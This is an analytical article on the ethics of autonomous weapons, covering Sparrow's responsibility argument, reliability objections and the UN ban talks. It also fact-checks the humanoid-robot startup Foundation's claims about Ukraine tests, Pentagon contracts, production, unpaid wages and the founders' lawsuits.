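### The argument from responsibility

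Sparrow published the best-known philosophical argument against autonomous weapons in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots". He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a human pilot did this, we would want to try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow asked whom we could try instead, and argued that there was nobody. His argument can be set out like this:

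1. To fight a war justly, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. When an autonomous weapon chooses to kill, the only candidates are the people who designed it, the officer who sent it and the machine.
3. Holding the designers responsible would be unfair if they had warned of the weapon's limits. The more autonomous it is, the less they can predict or control its choices.
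4. Holding the officer responsible would be unfair for a similar reason, since the officer's orders did not determine which target the weapon chose.
5. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. So nobody can fairly be held responsible, and using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow's reason for premise 1 is respect for the enemy. He argues that if we kill people in war, the least we owe them is that someone be held responsible for their deaths. This argument would apply even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

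Horowitz was replying to objections of this general kind, not to Sparrow's paper. He told Duncan that commanders would decide to use force and obtain legal clearance before the US military used a more advanced autonomous weapon. The last point at which a person is responsible may move, he said, but "human responsibility never goes away", at least under the Pentagon's policy. His reply contradicts premise 4. On his view, the officer who sends the weapon is responsible for what it does, just as an artillery officer is responsible for shells that land out of sight.

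Horowitz seems right about many cases. Suppose an officer sends an autonomous Phantom into an apartment building, knowing that in tests it mistook one unarmed person in 50 for a gunman. The robot shoots a man holding a drill. The officer did not choose the man as a target, but knowingly put everyone in the building at risk. It seems fair to hold both the officer and the officials who approved a weapon with that record responsible for the man's death.

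A mistake that nobody had reason to expect is a harder case. If the robot had passed every test and then shot a woman because the pattern on her coat confused its software, the Pentagon could still name the officer as responsible, and an investigation could end the officer's career. But as Sparrow argues, assigning blame under a policy doesn't make it fair. Horowitz leaves that problem open by qualifying his claim with "at least according to Pentagon policy".

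But Premise 1 may be too strong. If a carefully maintained missile breaks up in flight and kills a farmer, perhaps nobody is to blame, yet few people would conclude that using missiles is always unjust. Sparrow could answer that the missile malfunctioned while the Phantom chose. That difference matters if the robot's choices resemble a person's, but today's target-recognition software is arguably closer to the missile. His argument is therefore weakest against simple weapons. Sparrow himself says it is hard to worry much about a modern anti-tank mine that can tell a tractor from an armored vehicle.

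Who should be held responsible when one of Foundation's robots kills someone depends on which kind of robot the company builds. If an operator picks the target and fires, the operator is the obvious person to hold responsible. If the operator only approves the robot's suggestions, the army might blame someone who had three seconds to correct a machine. That would put responsibility on a person, as the Pentagon wants, but possibly on the wrong person.

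### Whether the machine would make fewer mistakes

Gariepy of Clearpath objects on practical grounds. "The technology is not ready yet," he told Duncan. "They fail in unexpected ways." He asks people whether they would let a robot manage all their email, a much less serious job than deciding whom to kill.

He has never claimed that such weapons are impossible to build. In 2014, when a reporter asked how far away weapons that could decide for themselves when and where to fire were, he replied, "We can do it right now, with parts I bought off the Internet" (Fast Company, *This military robotics company vows to never make a killer robot*, 2014). The obstacle was reliability. AI has improved enormously since then, so this objection could weaken in a way that Sparrow's would not.

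In UN talks in 2026, American officials said that AI and automation can "make the use of force more precise and accurate". One official added that human judgment in war is "often flawed, even when legally compliant". That is certainly true of frightened or exhausted soldiers, and a robot has no fear for its life. But the mistakes people make do not show that a machine would make fewer. Showing that would require tests in which both face the same situations, including ones that the machine's developers had not prepared it for.

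The accuracy an autonomous weapon would need is also unsettled. Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* contrasts a weapon with a 90 percent chance of hitting the intended target with one that has a 99.9999 percent chance. Over 10,000 attacks, the first would miss about 1,000 times, while the second would have about a 1 percent chance of missing even once.

Such averages don't capture part of Gariepy's worry. A thousand Phantoms with the same software would tend to make the same mistake, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary. If the software mistook crutches for rifles, every robot might do so until someone noticed, and an enemy who discovered the fault could exploit it. Testing can measure how often a machine fails in known conditions, but it is much less useful for predicting failures in conditions nobody thought to include. A human operator would catch some of these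 failures, which is a good reason to keep one even if the software is more accurate on average.

### Calls for a ban and the UN talks

António Guterres has made the most prominent call for a ban. "Some decisions must remain forever human," he said in Geneva on 6 July 2026, at a new UN forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. "None more than taking a human life" (Global Issues, *From AI to 'killer robots'*, 2026). He wants international law to prohibit autonomous weapons, and "forever" suggests that he would not change his mind if they became more accurate. In September he came closer to Sparrow's concern when he told the General Assembly that the main threat from AI was a lack of accountability and oversight, not the technology itself (Moyo, *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*, 2026).

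Pope Leo XIV has also spoken out against developing autonomous weapons. KFBK News Radio's *UN Chief Calls For Ban On AI-Controlled Killer Robots* (2026) reports that he supports a ban and has warned that AI could make war more feasible. His warning resembles Kavanagh's objection that countries will fight more readily when fewer of their soldiers are at risk, and would also apply to teleoperated robots.

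Governments have discussed a treaty at the UN for over a decade. The main talks take place in a group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a ban. The United States came close to doing so in 2026, when its official told the group not to develop a standard that "stigmatizes innovation and hampers technological progress." The talks had produced no treaty by July 2026. The group was due to report to a conference of the convention's members that November, and it is unclear whether the conference agreed on anything that would lead to a treaty.

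In October, Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, said AI was "on track to crowd out human decision-making" in warfare (Wright, 2026).

Even if countries agreed on a treaty banning autonomous weapons, it might not affect Foundation's first armed robots. It would generally allow a Phantom whose operator selects each target and fires, and it would not bind the United States unless the country joined. It would matter more for the later robots that Pathak described to Duncan, especially if Foundation wanted to sell them to countries that had signed.

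## What Foundation has built, tested and sold

Foundation's plans for armed robots depend on whether it can build working robots in large numbers, and so far it has built few. The company said it would make at least 10,000 in 2026, but a source inside Foundation put the year's output at fewer than 200. Federal records list only $3.22 million in contracts for its subsidiary, though the company has said it won a $24 million Pentagon contract. It has also said that it tested two of its Phantom robots in Ukraine, but those tests probably never happened. By December 2026 the company had fallen behind on its payroll, and two of its founders were accusing each other of misusing its money.

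### Whether the robots reached Ukraine

Foundation's account of its work in Ukraine grew over about four months. In March, *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (Levytska, 2026) repeated a TIME report that Foundation had handed over two MK-1s in February, initially to help with reconnaissance at the front. In April, Pathak told Business Insider he did not want to "overstate" a pilot there, though he also spoke of "significant interest". Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine* cited a CNBC report that tests were continuing with backing from the US government and help from Ukrainian officials. Foundation called the pilot the first known deployment of humanoid robots in a combat theater. In June, Pathak told the BBC that the testing in Ukraine included weaponization.

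Focal News contradicted most of this on 14 November. Craig Smith, a journalist who accompanied Foundation's team, said they never crossed the border. Brave1, the Ukrainian defense technology program, confirmed that no demonstrations took place. LeBlanc, whom TIME had interviewed about the robots, partly backed down by email, saying he had not meant to suggest "we'd actually delivered a demo."

Smith is the best witness, because he was on the trip and has no known stake in the company. Focal News paraphrases him, so "they" could mean the people or the robots. The robots could have gone on without the team, but sending two prototypes into a war zone without the engineers who knew how to run them would be odd. Foundation said that Ukrainian officials had taken part, and Brave1, as an official program for testing new military technology, would probably have known about that, though it might not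 hear about every private trial with a single brigade.

LeBlanc's email is harder to dismiss because he wrote it before Pathak fired him on 25 November, while he was still an executive and a shareholder. It undercut one of the company's best-known claims, but he denied only that there had been a demonstration, not that the robots had entered Ukraine. Foundation may have shipped two robots toward Ukraine, talked to Ukrainian officials outside the country and later described the trip as a pilot. That would explain the officials' involvement, but not the supply runs in dangerous areas that the company also described.

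According to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026), Foundation says its trials in Ukraine showed that the robots needed to get up by themselves after a fall, and needed stronger joints and a longer battery life. These are sensible lessons, but Foundation could have learned all of them by testing the robots on muddy ground in California.

Nearly all the articles that mention the tests trace back to interviews with Foundation, so their number adds little evidence. Three days after the Focal News report, Wilkins still wrote that the company had sent two robots to the front lines. In December, Maxwell wrote more cautiously that Foundation had "explored" sending unarmed robots to Ukraine for reconnaissance.

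A dated video from a named Ukrainian brigade would be strong evidence that a test took place in Ukraine. Ukrainian units like to publicize their robots, as the 3rd Army Corps did with its machine-gun robot, but none is known to have said it worked with a Phantom. Foundation does not seem to have publicly answered Smith or Brave1. Most likely, no test took place in Ukraine, which makes Pathak's remark about weaponization tests there very hard to believe.

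### Whether a Phantom has fired a weapon

There is no public evidence that a Phantom has ever fired a weapon. Some reports suggest otherwise, mainly by using stronger words than the evidence supports. Levytska wrote that the MK-1 can "operate" small arms from pistols to M-16 rifles. That claim is probably based on the TIME reporter's visit, when the robot held several guns, one of them a replica.

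A photograph from Foundation in *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline* is captioned "Phantom MK-1 robot and Mike LeBlanc during a robot weapon test". The test could have been anything from closing the robot's hand around a grip to firing live rounds. Foundation would have had good reason to release any footage of a Phantom hitting a target, since it was looking for military customers and had already published a rather slow video of the robot loading a mortar. The Pentagon or the company's lawyers may have objected, but more likely no such footage existed.

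The mortar in the May video is the only weapon Foundation has shown a Phantom performing a task with. In late July, ntv still used a picture of an MK-1 loading a mortar to illustrate *Eric Trumps humanoide Kampfroboter kommen näher* (2026). A trained crew can load a round every few seconds, but Focal News reported that the robot failed to finish the same task in 15 minutes during a visit to the company that month.

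One bad demonstration is weak evidence that the robot is unreliable, because a loose cable or a software fault can ruin any demonstration. The video is even weaker evidence of reliability, because a company can film a task 20 times and publish the one attempt that worked, while a visitor sees whatever happens that day. Foundation has not published a success rate, which an army would want to know. Reliability also affects safety when a robot loads a mortar, since a robot that drops a live round beside the tube could kill the crew it was supposed to protect.

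On other visits, reporters have mostly seen peaceful demonstrations. The BBC's reporter, in the article on Hiru News, had expected something "combat-like" but found the robot working with toy blocks. Pathak then pushed it around the room to demonstrate its balance. Business Insider noted the large gap between a humanoid that slowly cleans a test kitchen and one that can use a carbine in a firefight.

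Pathak spoke to WIRED in July about unveiling something within a couple of months, but no armed Phantom appears to have followed. The same month, Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) gave 2027 as his earliest date, and Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the Euronews report, added that the robots were mainly doing transport work for now.

Foundation took a softer line when it presented the MK-2 in November. InternetUA reported that the company was concentrating its defense work on logistics but did not rule out armed versions if the US military asked for them. The company also supported military use only if a person kept the final decision on force. This is stricter than Pathak's position in the summer, when he told Duncan that he wanted to reduce human involvement in urgent situations. He may have changed his mind, or the company may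 have been choosing its words for a product launch. Foundation still wants to weaponize its robots but has not shown a weaponized one.

### The MK-1's limits and the promises for the MK-2

The MK-1 is poorly suited to work outdoors. InternetUA lists a usual payload of 20 kg, a short battery life and too little protection against moisture and dust. Pathak had told Business Insider in April that robot soldiers would need longer battery life and would have to withstand water, dust and shock. Even if the two robots had reached the Ukrainian front in February, they could have worked safely only in fairly dry and sheltered places, and not for long.

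Some descriptions make the MK-1 sound more like a machine built for military use. According to *这家机器人公司拟向俄乌战场部署人形机器人士兵* (2026), an article on the Chinese trade site RFID世界网, its motors run quietly and its heat signature resembles a person's. In theory, the heat signature could fool an enemy using an infrared sight. That might be useful in a decoy, but it would be a drawback on a supply run, because drone pilots hunting for infantry would mistake the robot for a soldier and attack it.

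Foundation says the MK-2 fixes many of these problems. The new robot can carry up to 91 kg, according to InternetUA, and is protected against rain and dust. Pathak said a simpler design had halved the cost of materials and parts. The robot's updated control system, Cortex II, learns physical tasks by watching people, and the company says 60 demonstrations may be enough to teach it one operation.

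The payload figure deserves some caution because it would have the MK-2 carrying its own weight, which Pathak has given as 200 pounds (about 91 kg). Foundation had earlier promised 80 kg, and the Chinese article from June mentions only a doubling of the MK-1's capacity. Companies that make humanoid robots also don't always distinguish between lifting a weight once and walking a kilometer with it. Even at the higher figure, moving the 200 kg of ammunition in the earlier example would take three trips.

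Sixty demonstrations would be impressively few if the robot could then do the task in new places, but much less impressive if it had only learned to pick up one kind of box from one table. Foundation's figure does not show which is true, and no outside laboratory is known to have tested the MK-2. Focal News reported on 14 November that the robot had not yet been shown publicly. On 24 November InternetUA described the launch, with early production planned for the beginning of 2027. The company was already having trouble paying the people who would build the robot.

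### The $24 million contract

Foundation's figures for its military business have also varied. In February 2026 Abdullahi reported at least $18 million in military contracts. By April the figure was $24 million. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had secured "a $24 million contract with the Pentagon", and Fox Business anchor Maria Bartiromo said Foundation had "just secured" it.

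Other outlets described several research contracts instead of one. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son* said the money was for testing whether humanoids could breach enemy positions. RFID世界网 described feasibility trials of inspection, logistics and weapon handling for the Army, Navy and Air Force. The progressive news site Common Dreams wrote that Foundation's robots would work in Ukraine under the contract, which seems to combine two separate claims by the company.

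According to Focal News, federal spending records list no $24 million contract for Foundation. Its subsidiary, Boardwalk Robotics, holds four contracts totaling $3.22 million, about 13 percent of the claimed amount. A year before the Fox Business announcement, Boardwalk's research partner, the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, won an award, apparently for about $24 million.

The similar amounts suggest that Foundation was counting its partner's award as its own. Wilkins's report that the $24 million contract came from the purchase of Boardwalk gives this some support. If Boardwalk does part of the institute's work, Foundation may receive a share of the money as a subcontractor, and a spokesperson could have described a role in a $24 million program as a $24 million contract.

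This explanation is uncertain because it doesn't account for the $18 million figure in February, when the institute already had its award. Public spending records can also leave out classified work, and money that reaches a company through another contractor is easy to miss. Foundation could resolve the question by publishing the contract numbers. Until it does, $3.22 million is the best-supported figure. If the claim relies on the institute's award from the year before, "just secured" seems wrong.

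The difference matters a great deal to a company with roughly 80 employees. If each costs $150,000 a year, which is a guess and perhaps a low one for San Francisco, the staff cost $12 million a year. A $24 million contract would pay them for two years, while $3.22 million would pay them for just over three months.

Maxwell reports that Foundation's contracts largely involve research and development, including work on robots that could eventually transport supplies or help build equipment. An army that pays for research can learn whether a robot might be useful without committing to buy one. Many military products start this way, though many are never bought.

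### Talks with Homeland Security

In August, Pathak told Fox News Digital that Foundation was talking to "almost all national security government bodies" and starting to negotiate contracts. The company said it had already demonstrated its technology to Department of Homeland Security officials. Pathak imagined Phantoms watching rugged parts of the southern border and alerting federal agents when they detected people.

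The department told Fox News that it had no pilots or "active prime contracts" with Foundation, nor any agreements short of a contract (*Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance*, 2026, a repost of the Fox article). This is compatible with what Pathak said, because a company can hold meetings and give demonstrations without reaching an agreement. Despite its headline, *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* (Wilkins, 2026) also described contracts as some way off.

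The plan does not require a weapon, and a Phantom that only reported what it saw would be doing the kind of government work that Boston Dynamics accepts. But the robot would have to walk for hours in heat and dust, where the MK-1 is weakest, and a drone or a pole-mounted camera could do much of the watching for less money. Foundation would need to find stretches of the border where a walking robot was worth the extra cost.

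### Eric Trump's role

Foundation appointed Eric Trump as its chief strategy adviser in March 2026, according to Business Insider. The next month he appeared on Fox Business with Pathak to promote the company and its Pentagon work. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts called the contracts "corruption in plain sight."

Foundation answered that the president's son had been an investor before he became an adviser, and that he and the company shared ideas about bringing manufacturing back to the United States, RFID世界网 reports. This responds to the suspicion that Foundation gave him a title to win a particular contract, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. An investor profits when the government buys from the company, so the conflict arguably began when he invested, before he became an adviser.

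The timeline is a somewhat better defense for Foundation than its own answer. Boardwalk was already doing military research when Foundation bought it in 2024, and a month before appointing Trump, Foundation was already claiming at least $18 million in contracts. His appointment can't explain most of the business the company says it has. It is unclear when he first invested, and nobody has published evidence that he influenced an award.

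Warren's criticism also assumed that the $24 million figure was accurate. If Foundation has only $3.22 million in contracts through Boardwalk, any corruption would have involved much less money. But the company could not easily make this point in its defense without admitting that it had exaggerated.

The stronger worry is about contracts Foundation has not yet won. It is pitching robots to the Army, Navy, Air Force and DHS, whose leaders all answer to the president. An official who thought the Phantom was a poor product might hesitate to reject a company the president's son had invested in, even without pressure from the White House. Since the robot's usefulness is in doubt, independent testing would protect against this better than the company's assurances about when the son invested.

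### Production targets and output

Foundation has announced many production targets, most of them in the thousands:

- In 2025 the founders told NBC Bay Area that the company would be making 10,000 to 20,000 robots a year by the end of 2026, as Maxwell reports. In October of that year NewsNation gave the aim for 2026 as 10,000.
- In 2026 The Next Web reported a target of 50,000 robots by 2027.
- In June 2026 RFID世界网 described an ambition to mass-produce several thousand that year.
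- Later plans included a factory that would open in October with room to make 5,000 robots a year, and another for 50,000 a year, which the company would start building early the following year. Webull, an investment platform, carried these figures from a Reuters report.
- By December the plan was to move to a larger space and make 5,000 robots in 2027, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026).

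A source at Foundation told NBC Bay Area that the company had built fewer than 200 robots in 2026. That is less than 2 percent of the 10,000 that NewsNation reported as the year's target, and less than 1 percent of the 20,000 at the top of the founders' range. The source is anonymous, but Pathak himself gave a lower number in September, when he said Foundation had rolled out around ten. Both figures could be right if most of the robots stay in Foundation's building to produce training data, or if many are unfinished.

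Foundation's parts orders also suggest that it was planning on a smaller scale than it told reporters. In 2025 it commissioned $2.2 million of components from Baro Studio, a South Korean manufacturer, for a production plan of 100 robots. This may have been only a first batch, but a company that expected to build 10,000 robots the next year would normally have been arranging parts for thousands, because motors and gears can take months to make.

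To make 5,000 robots in 2027, Foundation would have to finish about 14 a day. In 2026 it made about four a week at most. That is a very large jump for a company that has just introduced a new model and owes money to its suppliers, though Unitree has shown that a robot maker can sell thousands of humanoids in a year.

Foundation's civilian record is hard to judge. The company told Reuters that its MK-1 robots had helped build more than 24,000 vehicles in 2025, but that figure does not show how many robots were working or how often a person had to correct them. A single robot that handled one part on each car, at one car a minute, would get through 24,000 cars in 400 hours, or ten 40-hour weeks.

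Foundation plans to lease robots to industrial customers for about $100,000 a year each and is developing a $300,000 version for government buyers. The company did not name any customers or disclose confirmed orders.

The military price is three times what Politis had reported, which would make the MK-2 compare less favorably with Ukraine's ground robots. If the chance of losing a robot at each crossing is 2 percent, as assumed earlier, the army would lose an average of about $34,000 in robots by using an MK-2 to move 200 kg of ammunition in three trips. That is ten times the loss with a $30,000 ground robot.

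### Missed pay and unpaid bills

Foundation failed to pay its employees on 30 October 2026. A spokesperson later confirmed delays in three payroll periods, said the company had since paid two of them and promised that everyone would eventually receive the pay they were owed. Staff also lost their health coverage, as IBTimes UK's *Crisis at Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup as Workers Lose Health Insurance* (2026) reported on 24 November. Foundation sought emergency financing.

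The Next Web reported that Foundation was seeking $500 million at a valuation of more than $3 billion, and Wilkins put its value at $3.4 billion. A valuation is what investors think a company's shares are worth, or what the company hopes they will think, and it brings in no cash unless investors buy new shares.

Suppliers and former staff say that Foundation owes them money too. Baro Studio sued in August for $1.25 million in unpaid manufacturing costs, and a judge has since ruled, apparently in Baro's favor. Brandon Shrewsbury, Foundation's chief robotics engineer until his dismissal in December 2025, sued in July over $100,000 in severance and expenses. According to court documents, the former head of people had texted him in February that the payment was still waiting for Pathak's approval. LeBlanc's lawsuit alleges that Foundation owes vendors and creditors around $7 million in total.

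These debts directly affect the production plan. A manufacturer that had to sue over parts for 100 robots is unlikely to supply parts for 5,000 without payment in advance, and other suppliers will have read about the case. Engineers who stay at Foundation must now consider whether their next paycheck will arrive, and they can find other jobs because robotics firms have been hiring.

### The loan and the founders' lawsuits

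Much of the dispute between Pathak and LeBlanc concerns a $4.6 million loan. In August 2025, when Pathak was Foundation's only board member, he authorized the company to lend him the money to buy a waterfront home in Sausalito, near San Francisco, according to court documents cited by Focal News. LeBlanc says the company did not disclose the loan to investors. Foundation's attorneys say that it did and that the loan was legal.

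Pathak told employees that the house had nothing to do with the company's financial problems. He said he had invested his own money in Foundation and taken only a nominal salary. He borrowed the $4.6 million more than a year before the first missed payroll, so the loan may not have caused the shortage by itself. But repaying it in the autumn would have covered more than four months of pay, on the same rough estimate of $12 million a year for staff.

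LeBlanc says he was pressing for repayment and for documents about the loan, and that Pathak fired him in retaliation. He filed his lawsuit on 2 December in Los Angeles, alleging wrongful termination, defamation and unpaid wages, and called Pathak a "serial fraudster". According to the complaint, Pathak gave "embezzlement, misappropriation, or fraud" as the cause for firing him. LeBlanc denies the accusation.

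Maxwell reports more detailed accusations from Foundation's attorneys, who say LeBlanc used the company's money and employees to promote himself, his recent book and a competing robotics company he founded. They cite more than $63,000 in charges over 16 days, including about $12,000 in airfare and a $12,384 Airbnb stay. They also allege $1.4 million in charges without itemized receipts or a documented business purpose. The published figures are not enough to tell whether the missing receipts reflect theft, poor bookkeeping or frequent travel.

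No court is known to have ruled on either founder's accusations. Both men have money at stake. LeBlanc says the firing endangers his shares in the company, and Pathak could face demands to repay the loan. The dispute was still spreading through the international technology press on 6 December, when *Foundation Future Industries, stipendi saltati e CEO sotto accusa* (Violante, 2026) described the missed wages and the firing as a crisis for the company.

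Control of Foundation is also in dispute. LeBlanc argues that firing him required the unanimous approval of the board, which included him. Pathak's attorneys say the firing was legally justified. The dispute matters to any investor considering a rescue, because a court that agreed with LeBlanc might undo the firing or award him damages that the company can't easily pay.

Foundation has lost LeBlanc because of the conflict. He was its link to the Marine Corps and its most experienced robotics entrepreneur, and the company may not be able to replace him quickly even if it has the money. Pathak now has to sell generals an unproven robot without him, while explaining why the company has not paid its staff on time.

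### The main claims and the evidence

| Foundation's claim | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| It tested two MK-1s in Ukraine in early 2026 | Focal News, November 2026: Smith says they never crossed the border, and Brave1 says there were no demonstrations | Probably false |
| The MK-1 can handle weapons | It held guns in February 2026 and loaded a mortar in a May video, but failed to do so in 15 minutes in July | True in a limited sense, with no known shot fired |
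| It won a $24 million Pentagon contract, April 2026 | Focal News: $3.22 million to Boardwalk and a separate award to its research partner | Probably overstated |
| It was starting to negotiate government contracts, including with DHS, August 2026 | DHS: no agreement, pilot or active prime contract | Talks are plausible, but there was no deal |
| It would make at least 10,000 robots in 2026 | Maxwell, December 2026: fewer than 200, according to a company source | Missed by more than 98 percent |
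| The MK-2 will carry 91 kg and enter early production in early 2027 | InternetUA, November 2026: company figures, with no known outside test | Unproven, and doubtful without new money |
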